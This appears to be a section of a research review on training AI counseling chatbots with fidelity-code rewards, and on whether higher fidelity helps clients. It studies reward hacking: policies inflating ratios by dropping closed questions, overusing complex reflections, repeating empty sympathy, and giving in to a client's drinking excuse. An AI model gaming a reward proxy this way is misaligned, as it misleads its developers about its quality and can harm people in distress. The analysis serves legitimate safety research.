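The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. The policy wrote answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the researchers compared how probable those answers were with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being prompted. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the time the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training judge's score kept rising. Nobody in the work described here has tried this on counseling codes, but it would take little effort.

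### The arithmetic of ratios

Suppose a session has 10 reflections, 5 of them complex, and 10 questions, 5 of them open. A policy could improve its summary measures just by omitting some of these reflections or questions.

| Session | Reflections (complex + simple) | Questions (open + closed) | Reflection-to-question ratio | Complex share | Open share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
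| Without the closed questions | 5 + 5 | 5 + 0 | 2.0 | 50% | 100% |
| Without four simple reflections | 5 + 1 | 5 + 5 | 0.6 | 83% | 50% |
| Without either, and with two fewer open questions | 5 + 1 | 3 + 0 | 2.0 | 83% | 100% |

Dropping the closed questions raises the reflection-to-question ratio from "fair" to "good" on the MITI. Dropping simple reflections raises the share of reflections that are complex but lowers the ratio, which a policy can raise again by asking even fewer questions. The last session reaches the top level on all three measures, but it is just the original session with eleven replies removed.

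The missing closed questions and simple reflections may have mattered. Counselors can use a closed question to ask directly about suicide risk, as in "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A simple reflection lets a client correct a misunderstanding before the counselor builds on it.

Dropping questions also becomes more rewarding as the ratio of reflections to questions rises. With R reflections and Q questions, dropping a question makes the ratio R ÷ (Q − 1), while adding a reflection makes it (R + 1) ÷ Q. Dropping a question gives the higher ratio whenever R is at least Q. With ten reflections and five questions, for example, adding a reflection raises the ratio from 2.0 to 2.2, while dropping a question raises it to 2.5. A policy can replace the dropped question with information, which doesn't count toward the ratio.

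Totals have the opposite weakness, since a policy can raise them by talking more. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the MITI's total of MI-adherent replies as a plain sum, so it can only grow as the counselor adds affirmations and requests for collaboration.

A counselor can also score well on one ratio and badly on another. *CAMI* tested five counselors built on GPT-4o and found that 92% to 99% of their questions were open, far above the 70% that counts as expert and above the 52% in good human sessions. But the counselors made only 0.18 to 0.56 reflections per question, and the experts who assessed the CAMI counselor complained that it asked too many questions. These counselors had no reward training, but because nearly all their questions were already open, a reward for open questions would have corrected almost nothing.

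### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

The *CAMI* researchers suspected that a rival with 82.4% complex reflections was overusing them. That suspicion goes back to *Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (2024), in which Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues built an animated counselor on GPT-4 and had eight MI experts play its clients. One of the main complaints was that the counselor relied too heavily on complex reflections. "Sometimes it doesn't need to be so complex," one expert said, adding that too much complexity can make clients feel that nobody is listening.

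In another test, Steenstra and colleagues had GPT-4 write its own replies to the clients in 12 recorded sessions about alcohol. Of its reflections, 63% were complex, compared with 52% of the human counselors'. A reward that increases with the share of complex reflections would score GPT-4's replies higher. *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025) argues that counselors who use too few simple reflections miss details and provoke resistance. However, the evidence that complex reflections are overused is expert opinion and a few interviews, and none of these studies measured whether clients do worse above a particular percentage.

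A developer who takes the concern seriously can reward a target band. For a measure x and a band from a to b, the reward could be

f(x) = max(0, 1 − d(x)/w),

where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest edge of the band, or zero inside it, and w sets how quickly the reward falls. Take a band of 45% to 65% complex reflections and a w of 20 percentage points. The original session above, at 50%, earns 1, while the version with 83% earns only about 0.08.

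In the *CAMI* comparison, good human sessions averaged below the levels that trainers recommend for both the reflection-to-question ratio and open questions, so a band built around those recommendations would push a policy away from what skilled counselors did. If the band is based on the human sessions instead, it should account for their spread as well as their average, since sessions with different clients should differ.

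A target band removes the incentive to overshoot, but a policy can still hit it mechanically by alternating simple and complex reflections whatever the client says. All sessions within the band score the same on that measure, so the rest of the reward has to distinguish good sessions from bad ones. The turn-by-turn strategy reward that Yang and colleagues used is harder to satisfy by alternating mechanically.

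### The right move at the wrong moment

The reversed reflection in DynaOpt's comparison, which made the parents the frustrated ones, had the form of a good reply. The experts who assessed *CAMI* found a subtler problem of the same kind. Its counselor kept reflecting what clients liked about the behavior they had come to change. Each reflection may be accurate, but it would get a minus sign under the MISC.

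Timing is just as hard to capture in a count. One of Steenstra and colleagues' experts said the counselor suggested switching away from alcohol before it had established that drinking was a problem for the client. It also tended to end the conversation as soon as the client accepted a small change, without making a plan or asking how confident the client felt. Suggesting a change and ending a session are both reasonable later on. The same experts gave the counselor 6.1 out of 7 for appropriate MI responses, so a counselor can have these faults and still get a favorable overall rating from experts.

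A policy can also repeat a helpful technique until it stops helping. *Doctor-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to interview patients, with each reply rewarded on eight qualities, including empathy and medical accuracy. Early in training, the model repeated sympathetic statements that raised its empathy score but carried little information. The developers noticed because they read about 50 high-scoring conversations a day.

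They adjusted the weights and relied on a veto that sets the reward to −1 after a serious failure of safety, reasoning or accuracy, however good the rest of the reply is. In one case, a patient with bronchitis mentioned taking over-the-counter medicines, and the model asked about steam therapy without asking which medicines they were. The reply scored 4 out of 5 for medical accuracy but received an overall reward of −1.

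This is much stricter than TherapyGym's penalty of 0.1 per violation. The developers say that later reviews confirmed the fix, but the size of the effect is unclear. They report that unsafe replies fell by 125%, and a rate can't fall by more than 100%. A veto also works only if the judge detects the failure, so it offers little protection against a plausible reflection of something the client never said.

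### Faults without a code

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a good judge uses an incomplete rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's when they didn't. Training made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The gains were mainly on criteria that an answer meets by including particular content.

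Most fidelity codes are of that type. A coder marks that a reflection, an affirmation or a homework assignment occurred, and only a few codes, such as Confront, mark a fault. TherapyGym's policy trained without a safety penalty fits the same pattern. It scored highest for understanding clients but usually failed to address a crisis.

Some proposed remedies change how the reward uses the criteria. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a review, argues that reducing a complex goal to one number encourages shortcuts, and recommends several separate signals. *RubricArmor* describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the policy never trains on the same rubric twice. Either could make a badly worded criterion harder to exploit, but neither gives the policy an incentive to avoid a fault that none of the criteria cover.

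### Writing penalties as the faults appear

Another option is to watch the policy during training and write new criteria when unwanted behaviors appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this in counseling with a method called Dynalize. Their main reward came from a model trained to predict which of two replies clinical psychologists would prefer. Unlike a fidelity code, it reflects expert judgment without any written definition of good practice.

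The policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, already tuned for clinical use. For 200 training steps, it wrote replies to excerpts from real counseling conversations. The researchers tracked quality separately with MindEval, in which the policy counsels 50 simulated patients and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score rose, peaked and then fell. The policy had picked up habits that it used with almost everyone:

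- it opened about 60% of replies with "Okay", up from almost none;
- it restated the client's message at length before asking anything;
- it asked several questions at once, or offered a menu of options;
- it gave unrequested explanations of how an exercise affects the brain or body;
- it told clients what they had realized before they had said so.

One client said he had met his wife after her dentist's appointment and they'd had ice cream together. The policy called this a lovely image and asked, "What was she like on that first date?", misreading an ordinary afternoon as the day they met. It then offered to talk about family or something else.

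Dynalize uses a second language model to look for such habits. Every five steps, that model reads 32 recent replies, with labels showing which ones scored above average for their conversation. It looks for flaws among the high scorers, because training is about to make those more common. If it finds a new flaw in at least two conversations, it writes a short description that a judge can check in a single reply. The judge then checks every new reply against all the active penalties, and the reward becomes

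r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalized habits in the reply),

where r_RM is the reward model's score. A penalty lapses when none of the sampled replies trigger it any more. Over the run, the method produced 20 penalties.

| Measure | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score, late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Penalized habits per reply, at the end | more than 4 | fewer than 2 |
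| MindEval, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| MindEval, after 200 steps | 3.37 | 3.80 |

The policy with penalties earned slightly less reward, but its conversations scored higher on MindEval. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found similar or larger differences. This check was necessary because the same model wrote the penalties, played the patients, and served as the main MindEval judge.

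About half of the late-training advantage comes from one criterion, which covers natural wording and avoiding repeated phrases. The policy trained with penalties led by 1.14 points on that criterion and by 0.19 to 0.35 on the other four, which include clinical competence and the relationship with the client. This is expected, since many of the penalties concern wordiness and stock phrasing. None of the 20 penalties targets a misreading like the one in the first-date example, although that policy did understand the ice cream story.

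Early stopping would also have helped. The best checkpoint from the reward model alone scored 3.69, which recovers about two-thirds of the late-training difference. But the reward did not show when to stop, so a developer would need a separate measure such as MindEval.

Baldo and colleagues tried two fixes, and neither worked. They let the policy hold several turns of conversation so that the reward model could take its repetitions into account, but MindEval scores still peaked and then declined. They also retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the known habits. Its accuracy on its test set barely changed (78.6%, against 78.5% before), and the policy again got worse as its reward rose. Most of the flaws Dynalize found in that run differed from the earlier ones. They included abrupt sign-offs such as "Night.", whereas the earlier replies had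 been too wordy.

Evolving penalties would be easy to add to a fidelity reward, but the two could conflict. A complex reflection states something the client has only implied, so it could also incur the penalty for attributing an insight too early. Dynalize also reacts only after a habit has appeared in several replies. A rare failure, such as missing one client's hint about suicide, might never appear in the sample.

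### When punishing one fault encourages another

Even a well-chosen penalty can have side effects. *Rolling With Resistance* examined what happens to MI counselors when training penalizes confrontation. It scores replies on goal persistence and relational attunement to distinguish confrontation (arguing or lecturing) from capitulation (staying warm but giving up on change). A good reply does well on both, and MI trainers call this rolling with resistance.

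The researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies instead of a numerical reward. For each pair it minimizes

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))]),

where x is the conversation, y_w the preferred reply, y_l the rejected one, π the model in training, π_ref the untrained model, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training makes the preferred reply more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were in the untrained model. As in DynaOpt's training, a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

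The results apply to fidelity rewards by close analogy, because the training did not use a fidelity score directly. A judge's two ratings determined which replies went into the pairs, and those ratings are based on ideas from the MITI.

The researchers found 452 points in AnnoMI conversations where a client had just argued against changing, and kept 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. They built two sets of reply pairs, which shared a pool of preferred replies but had different rejected ones. In a pair from one set, a client describes a morning coffee they treasure. The preferred reply reflects how much the ritual means, and the rejected one gives in by suggesting they leave it alone. In a pair from the other set, the rejected reply tells the client to set a quit date within a week or two.

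A judge from another model family compared each trained model's replies with those of its untrained version. A win rate of 0.5 means no difference. The table shows the effect of penalizing confrontation, averaged over three training runs per model.

| Model | Untrained replies that confront | Untrained replies that capitulate | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 8.5% | 0.40 | 0.61 |
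| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 3% | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 7% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Persistence fell in all nine runs across the three models, while attunement rose in two of the models. The third, Qwen2.5, confronted clients most often at the start, yet showed no measurable gain in attunement.

In one test conversation, a client says he doesn't drink a lot of beers in a row, just five or six over a whole evening. The untrained Qwen3 answers that this "can still be binge drinking" and asks how he feels about that. The trained model tells him he has a good point, and that what matters is "how the drinking happens rather than the total amount." This reply avoids an argument but supports his excuse.

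The judge lowered its persistence mark for this reply only from 3 to 2, which still counts as keeping change under discussion. The judge was instructed to give a 0 when a reply simply endorses the client's harmful view. A reward based on those marks would therefore have treated the reply as an acceptable way to roll with resistance. Counting MITI behavior codes might not catch the problem either, because the MITI has a code for confronting a client but none for giving in. Only the global ratings could penalize giving in, so a reward built from behavior counts alone would be one-sided in much the same way as the training pairs.

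The researchers also compared other ways of changing Qwen3's behavior:

| Method | Persistence win rate | Attunement win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| DPO against capitulation | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO against both faults equally | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| DPO against confrontation, loosely anchored | 0.26 | 0.73 |

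Loosening the anchor by lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 made the trade-off much worse. We would expect this from over-optimization, and it raises concern about training methods like TherapyGym's that have no such anchor.

Penalizing capitulation had no significant effect on Qwen3, probably because the model already seldom capitulated. The other two models yielded only 20 and 47 pairs, too few to test this properly. Scripted examples of bad counseling also failed to change the model's replies, which shifted only when the rejected examples included its own mistakes. Developers therefore need to know which mistakes their model makes before deciding what to penalize. Penalizing both faults equally gave a result between the two extremes and didn't avoid the trade-off.

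The added instruction did far better, raising attunement to 0.81 with no statistically significant drop in persistence. The researchers conclude that optimization, not attunement itself, causes the loss of persistence. But in the same instruction they also told the model to keep "the session's direction open", so they were asking for both qualities. The resulting persistence score of 0.45 is also uncertain enough to be compatible with DPO's 0.40. Imitation lowered persistence further, to 0.35, without penalizing confrontation, so penalties are evidently not the only kind of training that makes a counselor less persistent.

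The changes are also small in absolute terms. On the scale from 0 to 3, Qwen3 averaged 2.92 for persistence both before and after training against confrontation, while attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39. Only side-by-side comparison revealed the loss. The wording changed most, with the share of replies containing phrases like "you should" falling from 31% to 22%. Llama instead used more reflective phrases, which many fidelity scorers would reward. These appeared in 66% of its replies, up from 54%.

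Human coders had trouble with the same distinction. Three people with two years of counseling training marked 96 replies, and their average agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.42 for attunement but only 0.13 for persistence. One of them gave high persistence marks to pushy replies. When the coders compared replies in pairs, their majority agreed with the judge on persistence in 76% of the pairs with a clear preference, which supports the direction of the result more than its size.

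It also doesn't show how bad the loss of persistence is. In AnnoMI's human sessions, counselors scored higher for persistence in the poor sessions than in the good ones (1.95 against 1.66), because lecturing a client also keeps the discussion on change. Some of the persistence that the trained models lost may have been lecturing, which the training was supposed to remove.

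## Does higher fidelity help the people counseled?

Among human therapists, higher fidelity is only weakly associated with better client outcomes, and in some kinds of treatment there is no association. In a randomized trial, paying therapists for fidelity improved the treatment they delivered but did not detectably improve their patients' outcomes. These results weaken the case for a fidelity reward, although most of them come from trained therapists who differ little from one another.

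### How MI is supposed to work

MI's developers describe two ways a counselor's conduct can affect a client's behavior. In the technical one, skillful replies draw out change talk, and clients who argue for changing are more likely to change. In the relational one, the counselor's empathy and collaborative attitude help the client directly.

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested both paths by pooling 36 studies with 3,025 participants, most of whom used alcohol or other drugs. The original researchers supplied their correlations directly for 34 of the studies, so the averages probably omit few disappointing results.

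If half of the counselors count as skillful and half of all clients improve, a correlation of 0.20 between skill and improvement means that 60% of the skillful counselors' clients improve, compared with 40% of the others'. The outcome in the table is the amount of risky behavior, such as drinking, at follow-up, so a negative correlation is favorable.

| Measured in the session | Compared with | Correlation |
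|---|---|---|
| Number of MI-consistent replies | Amount of change talk | 0.55 |
| Number of MI-consistent replies | Amount of sustain talk | 0.40 |
| Number of MI-inconsistent replies | Amount of change talk | near zero |
| Number of MI-inconsistent replies | Amount of sustain talk | 0.16 |
| Share of replies that are MI-consistent | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.11 |
| Share of reflections that are complex | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.05 |
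| Reflection-to-question ratio | Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Amount of change talk | Risky behavior later | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Amount of sustain talk | Risky behavior later | 0.19 |
| Change talk as a share of change and sustain talk | Risky behavior later | −0.16 |
| Empathy rating | Risky behavior later | −0.04 (not significant) |
| MI Spirit (overall collaborative attitude) | Risky behavior later | −0.04 (not significant) |

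The two largest correlations are the least informative. Counts of counselor replies and client statements both rise with session length, whatever the counselor does. MI-consistent replies also correlate with sustain talk almost as strongly as with change talk, which makes sense because reflecting why someone enjoys drinking counts as MI-consistent.

Ratios remove the effect of session length, and a developer would probably use them as the reward. They are very weakly linked to the client's talk. The reflection-to-question ratio has no detectable link, and the link for the share of MI-consistent replies ranged from −0.28 to 0.34 across studies. Studies that follow the order of events give the theory more support. Magill and colleagues cite several in which change talk was more likely than sustain talk to follow an MI-consistent reply.

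Multiplying the correlations along the technical path roughly estimates its total strength. If MI-consistent practice helped only by shifting the balance of the client's talk, and both links were fully causal, its correlation with later behavior would be about 0.11 × 0.16, or 0.018. In the half-and-half example, 50.9% of the skillful counselors' clients would improve, against 49.1% of the others'. The product for MI-inconsistent replies, which work through sustain talk, is slightly larger at 0.16 × 0.19, or 0.03. The case for penalizing confrontation and unwanted advice is therefore slightly stronger than the case for rewarding MI-consistent replies, though AutoMISC missed nearly all the confrontations in live sessions.

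MI itself may still work well. Outcome trials have found it effective for several behaviors, and Magill and colleagues conclude from their small correlations that more must happen in sessions than the theory specifies. But the codes may not measure what makes MI effective, which would be a problem for anyone using them as a reward.

The failure of the relational path is also hard to interpret. Empathy ratings averaged 4.3 out of 5, and typical empathy was below "good" in only two of about 20 samples. The studies therefore compared very empathic counselors with slightly less empathic ones. Magill and colleagues recommend testing this path in ordinary clinics, where counselors differ more.

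### Adherence and competence in other therapies

Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, examined the same question in adult psychotherapy. They concluded that adherence and competence may play little role in symptom change, but advised caution because results varied so much between studies. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, examined the question again using 62 studies. They also summarized two reviews published in the intervening years, one by Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues on CBT and one by Collyer and colleagues on therapy for children. A positive correlation in this table means that higher fidelity went with better outcomes.

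| Review | Adherence and outcome | Competence and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, 2010 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Zarafonitis-Müller and colleagues, 2014 (CBT) | not significant | 0.24 |
| Collyer and colleagues, 2019 (children) | 0.10 | not significant |
| Power and colleagues, 2022, standard analyses | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.17 |
| Power and colleagues, 2022, analyses that group patients by therapist | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |

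Adherence is a weak predictor of outcome throughout. Even the significant result for children is tiny. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* notes that a correlation below 0.10 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in outcome. Automated scorers are probably better at detecting adherence than at judging competence, even though there is less evidence linking adherence to better outcomes.

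Competence looks more promising in the earlier rows, but its correlation drops to 0.03 in the last row. The analyses in that row account for the fact that patients who share a therapist also share everything else about that therapist, such as how easy the therapist is to talk to. The 0.03 comes from only seven samples, and its margin of error runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true figure could still be 0.17. Ratings that combined adherence and competence did better, with correlations of 0.15 in standard analyses and 0.23 in grouped ones. These correlations come from only four and three samples, respectively, and the studies defined the combined measure in different ways.

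The averages combine treatments for conditions in which the association between competence and outcomes differs. According to Power and colleagues, competence predicted outcomes best in treatments for anxiety and depression, and the CBT review found a correlation of 0.38 for depression. In treatments for addiction, the association was negative. A CTRS-based reward for treating depression therefore has better support than a fidelity reward for counseling people about drinking, the setting in which clinicians developed many of the MI codes.

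Even for CBT, the result does not always hold outside trials. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) examined therapists in ordinary practice. ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes* reports that the researchers saw room for improvement, such as more use of cognitive and behavioral techniques, but found no evidence that such improvements would affect patients' outcomes.

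### When more is not better

A standard correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so it can miss a curve. If therapists with adherence scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have patients who improve by 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2 points, the correlation is zero even though adherence matters a great deal.

Some studies have found curves of this kind, with the best outcomes at moderate adherence. A therapist with low adherence may leave out important parts of the treatment, while one who follows the manual rigidly may fail to respond to the individual client. Jacques Barber, who worked on the 2010 review, and his colleagues suggested that highly competent therapists might do best with only moderate adherence, because they know when to depart from the manual. They did not find this pattern in their own data, possibly because nearly all their therapists were competent.

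Branson and colleagues found a different pattern, according to *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*. CBT competence had no linear effect on outcomes, but the most competent 10% of therapists had better outcomes and the least competent 10% had the worst. If that is right, mid-range competence scores are poor predictors of how patients will do.

Rewarding every increase in the score makes sense only if neither pattern holds. If moderate adherence is best, the target bands described earlier would be suitable, but researchers would have to set them using client outcomes.

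### Why the correlations can mislead

A client who arrives on time, talks openly and tries the homework gives the therapist more chances to show skill, and is also more likely to get better. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. They assume that the therapist's skill has no effect, and that 70% of easy clients and 30% of difficult ones improve.

| | Sessions rated skillful | Sessions rated less skillful |
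|---|---|---|
| Easy clients | 80 | 20 |
| Difficult clients | 20 | 80 |
| Clients who improve | 62 of 100 | 38 of 100 |

The correlation between skill and improvement is 0.24, the same as in the CBT review. The timing of the ratings may account for part of it. When a study had rated competence at several points, Power and colleagues used the rating closest to the end of therapy. By then some patients had already improved, which may have made them easier to treat skillfully.

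The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If therapists work hardest with clients who are doing worst, skillful practice will be correlated with poor outcomes even if it helps. This might contribute to the negative association in addiction treatment, but we can't tell whether it does from correlations alone.

Researchers can reduce the client's effect on the rating by having an actor play the same client for every therapist. Similarly, TherapyGym's training compared four sessions with the same simulated client, so the policy could not earn a higher reward just by getting an easy client. Keeping the client the same makes the comparison of counselors fairer, but it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring session would help a real person more.

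Unreliable ratings make the link between fidelity and outcomes look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If competence ratings have a reliability of 0.52, as the practitioners' ratings in TherapyGym did, and the outcome measure has a reliability of 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.26.

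Trials weaken the link further because they select, train and supervise their therapists. If *r* is the correlation among therapists in general and *u* is the spread of fidelity in the trial divided by the spread in general, the correlation in the trial will be about

r_trial = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²).

If the general correlation were 0.40 and fidelity scores in the trial had half their usual spread, the correlation in the trial would be only 0.21. Power and colleagues therefore suggest that fidelity may matter more in routine care than their averages imply. Bergvall and colleagues' result counts against that. However, they thought only a few of their therapists needed to become more competent, so the spread may have been narrow there too.

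### Outside the range of trained therapists

Reward training moves a policy through fidelity levels that these studies hardly cover. TherapyGym's untrained model started far below the usual standard for trial therapists, so correlations among therapists near or above that standard provide little information about its rise from 0.15 to 0.57. Learning to set an agenda at all could help clients considerably, even if setting a slightly better one makes no difference.

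At the high end of fidelity, a policy can exceed skilled people, as MIThinker did in its share of MI-consistent replies. The benefit to the people counseled might stop rising with fidelity, or start to fall, beyond the human range, where researchers have no data.

A policy may also score high for different reasons than a counselor does. A counselor who makes many complex reflections has probably listened closely, because people usually produce them by listening, but a policy can get the same label by adding "and that scares you" to whatever the client said. The therapists in these studies did not train over thousands of sessions to raise their scores, so even a strong correlation between fidelity and client outcomes among them might not hold for a policy that did.

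### Paying therapists for fidelity

An experiment can avoid the problem of easy clients by randomly choosing which therapists to reward for fidelity. Garner, Godley and colleagues published such a trial in 2012, and it is the nearest human equivalent to rewarding a policy for process. It covered 29 community organizations that treated adolescents for alcohol and drug problems using the Adolescent Community Reinforcement Approach (A-CRA), a behavioral treatment with defined procedures. Therapists in both groups received the same 3.5-day workshop, telephone coaching and feedback on recorded sessions, according to the trial's protocol, *The Reinforcing Therapist Performance (RTP) experiment*.

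The researchers assigned whole organizations to one group or the other, so that paid and unpaid therapists did not work side by side. Garner, Lwin and colleagues (2018), in *Pay-for-performance as a cost-effective implementation strategy*, give the rules for the payments:

- $50 for each month in which a therapist competently delivered every component of at least one A-CRA procedure in a single session;
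- $200 for each patient who received at least 10 of 12 specified procedures within 14 weeks, over at least seven sessions.

A trained rater checked both targets from audio recordings. The researchers chose the second target because earlier studies had linked it to less substance use after treatment. The Mental Elf's *Pay for performance improves treatment implementation, not outcomes* reports the main results. Remission meant a month without substance use or related problems while living in the community.

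| Result | Usual support | Usual support plus payment |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist demonstrated competence | 8.9% | 24.0% |
| Patient received the target treatment | 2.5% | 17.3% |
| Patient in remission | 50.8% | 41.8% |

Payment clearly raised both measures it rewarded. Remission was nine points lower in the paid group, but this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.25). If that *p*-value is for the difference between the two percentages, the true effect could be anywhere from about 24 points worse to 6 points better.

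The trial was also unlikely to detect a benefit. Even with payment, fewer than one patient in five received the target treatment. Patients who received it had 1.91 times the odds of remission. If the treatment caused all of that difference, it would raise a patient's chance of remission from about 51% to 66%. But payment brought the treatment to only 15 more patients in every 100, so the expected gain across the whole group was about 2 percentage points. Better sessions could also have helped the other patients, but a trial of this size could not have detected such a small effect. The result therefore doesn't rule out that A-CRA helps when delivered in full.

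Some of the measured rise in delivery may also have come from therapists recording more sessions, without any change in the treatment. The researchers suggested that rates were low in both groups partly because therapists did not always record their sessions. A session without a recording could not earn a bonus, so therapists who were offered bonuses had a reason to record more. Nobody has shown how much of the difference between the groups this explains.

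Garner and colleagues later reported that payment had increased costs by 5% and had increased both the number of patients receiving the target treatment and days of abstinence by 325%. The last two increases match because the researchers calculated the second from the first. Across both groups combined, patients who received the target treatment were abstinent on about 15 percentage points more of their days, and the researchers multiplied this difference by the number of patients who received it. But patients had to attend at least seven sessions to count as having received the treatment, and those who keep attending may already be doing better, so the abstinence figure is not a randomized result. A developer would make the same mistake by using a correlation from human therapy to convert a gain in fidelity score into an estimated gain in wellbeing.

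The two payment targets may not be equally good proxies for patient outcomes. Medical Xpress' *Pay for performance may improve treatment implementation for adolescent substance use disorders* (2012) describes a later analysis in which receiving the target treatment was associated with remission, but the therapist's competence was not. The CBT review found the opposite pattern, in which competence predicted outcomes and adherence did not.

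### A chatbot for smokers

Very few studies have measured both a chatbot's fidelity and its effect on real people. The University of Toronto group that developed AutoMISC did so with MIBot, a chatbot that counsels smokers. They tested two versions, both built on GPT-4o without reward training. In one version, a single prompted model wrote each reply. In the other, one model first chose a technique, such as a complex reflection, and another wrote a reply using it. Ali and colleagues recruited adults online who smoked at least five cigarettes a day. Participants rated their confidence in quitting from 0 to 10 before the conversation and again a week later.

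| Measure | Single model (106 people) | Technique chosen first (93 people) |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent replies | 99% | 99% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Change talk, share of change and sustain talk | 68% | 64% |
| Empathy, as participants rated it (out of 50) | 42 | 36 |
| Gain in confidence after a week | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gain in how important quitting seemed | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The study had no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused the gain in confidence. The researchers kept mainly people with low confidence, and people selected for a low score tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has changed. If smokers averaged 5 on this scale and scores a week apart correlated at 0.7 (both figures are invented), people who started at 2.7 would rise to about 3.4 without any counseling. Confidence rose by 1.3 with an older version of MIBot, which asked scripted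 questions and generated only the reflections. Confidence is also only a predictor of quitting, not a measure of it.

Choosing the technique first nearly doubled the reflection-to-question ratio, raising it from just below the MITI's "fair" level to most of the way to "good". Participants' confidence rose by the same amount with both versions, but they found the version with the higher ratio less empathic. Ali and colleagues suspect that forcing each reply into a chosen technique made the conversation less natural. The evidence is weak because the researchers tested the versions at different times on different people, without random assignment, but it runs against the assumption that a better ratio means a better counselor.

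They also calculated how well several session measures predicted each participant's gain in confidence.

| Session measure | Correlation, single model | Correlation, technique chosen first |
|---|---|---|
| MI-consistent replies | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Change talk, share of change and sustain talk | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Rise in the client's motivation during the session | 0.28 | 0.20 |

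The last measure scores each client statement from −2, for a commitment to keep smoking, to 2, for a commitment to quit, and takes the slope of the line that fits those scores best. Its correlation of 0.28 was the only one that remained significant after the researchers allowed for having run ten tests. (The *p*-value of 0.07 printed beside the correlation of 0.01 can't be right for 106 people, so one of those two numbers is probably a misprint.)

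The clients' statements predicted the gain better than the chatbot's replies did, as in the human studies. But the chatbot's share of MI-consistent replies varied by only one or two percentage points between sessions, too little to predict much. The clients' statements might also just have reflected who was already moving toward quitting.

A direct test would randomly assign smokers to versions of a chatbot that differ in fidelity, or to no counseling. Confidence gains in the Toronto study had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so detecting a half-point difference between two versions would take roughly 330 people in each. Detecting a difference in quit rates would probably take more.

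Developers seldom run such trials. In *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe studies with real clients as slow and costly, and raise ethical concerns about exposing people to unqualified chatbots. Like TherapyGym's developers, they use simulated clients instead. Their clients are based on 83 profiles of real smokers and follow MI theory closely. If the counselor breaks MI's principles, the program makes the client either refuse to answer or argue for continuing to smoke. This can help check whether a counselor practices MI as intended, but it can't show whether MI-consistent replies help people, because the researchers built the assumption that they do into the client.

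## Do these codes suit emotional support with no behavior to change?

The codes only partly suit this kind of support. The codes for listening fit almost any supportive conversation, but MI's codes for change talk assume the client has a behavior to change, and a therapist who sets no agenda or homework loses points on the CTRS. Many people who look for emotional support are grieving, lonely or at the end of a bad day, so training a policy on every code would encourage it to give them goals they never asked for.

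### One message under both schemes

Suppose someone writes: "It would have been Dad's birthday today. I laid a place for him at dinner without thinking, and then I just stood there." The table shows which items have something to measure in the conversation that follows.

| Items | Do they apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| MITI: Empathy, Partnership | Yes | The counselor can grasp what the empty place meant and let her choose what to talk about |
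| MITI: reflections, questions | Yes | "For a second he was still coming to dinner" is a complex reflection |
| MITI: Persuade, Confront | Yes, as faults | "You should join a bereavement group" is unasked advice |
| MITI: Affirm | Sometimes | The praise has to name a specific strength or effort |
| MITI: Emphasizing Autonomy | Barely | The code is for decisions about change |
| MITI: Cultivating Change Talk, Softening Sustain Talk | No | There is no change to argue for or against |
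| CTRS: understanding, interpersonal effectiveness | Yes | Both concern how the therapist listens and behaves |
| CTRS: feedback, collaboration, guided discovery, key thoughts | Partly | She may want to explore what the moment meant, but she hasn't brought a problem to solve |
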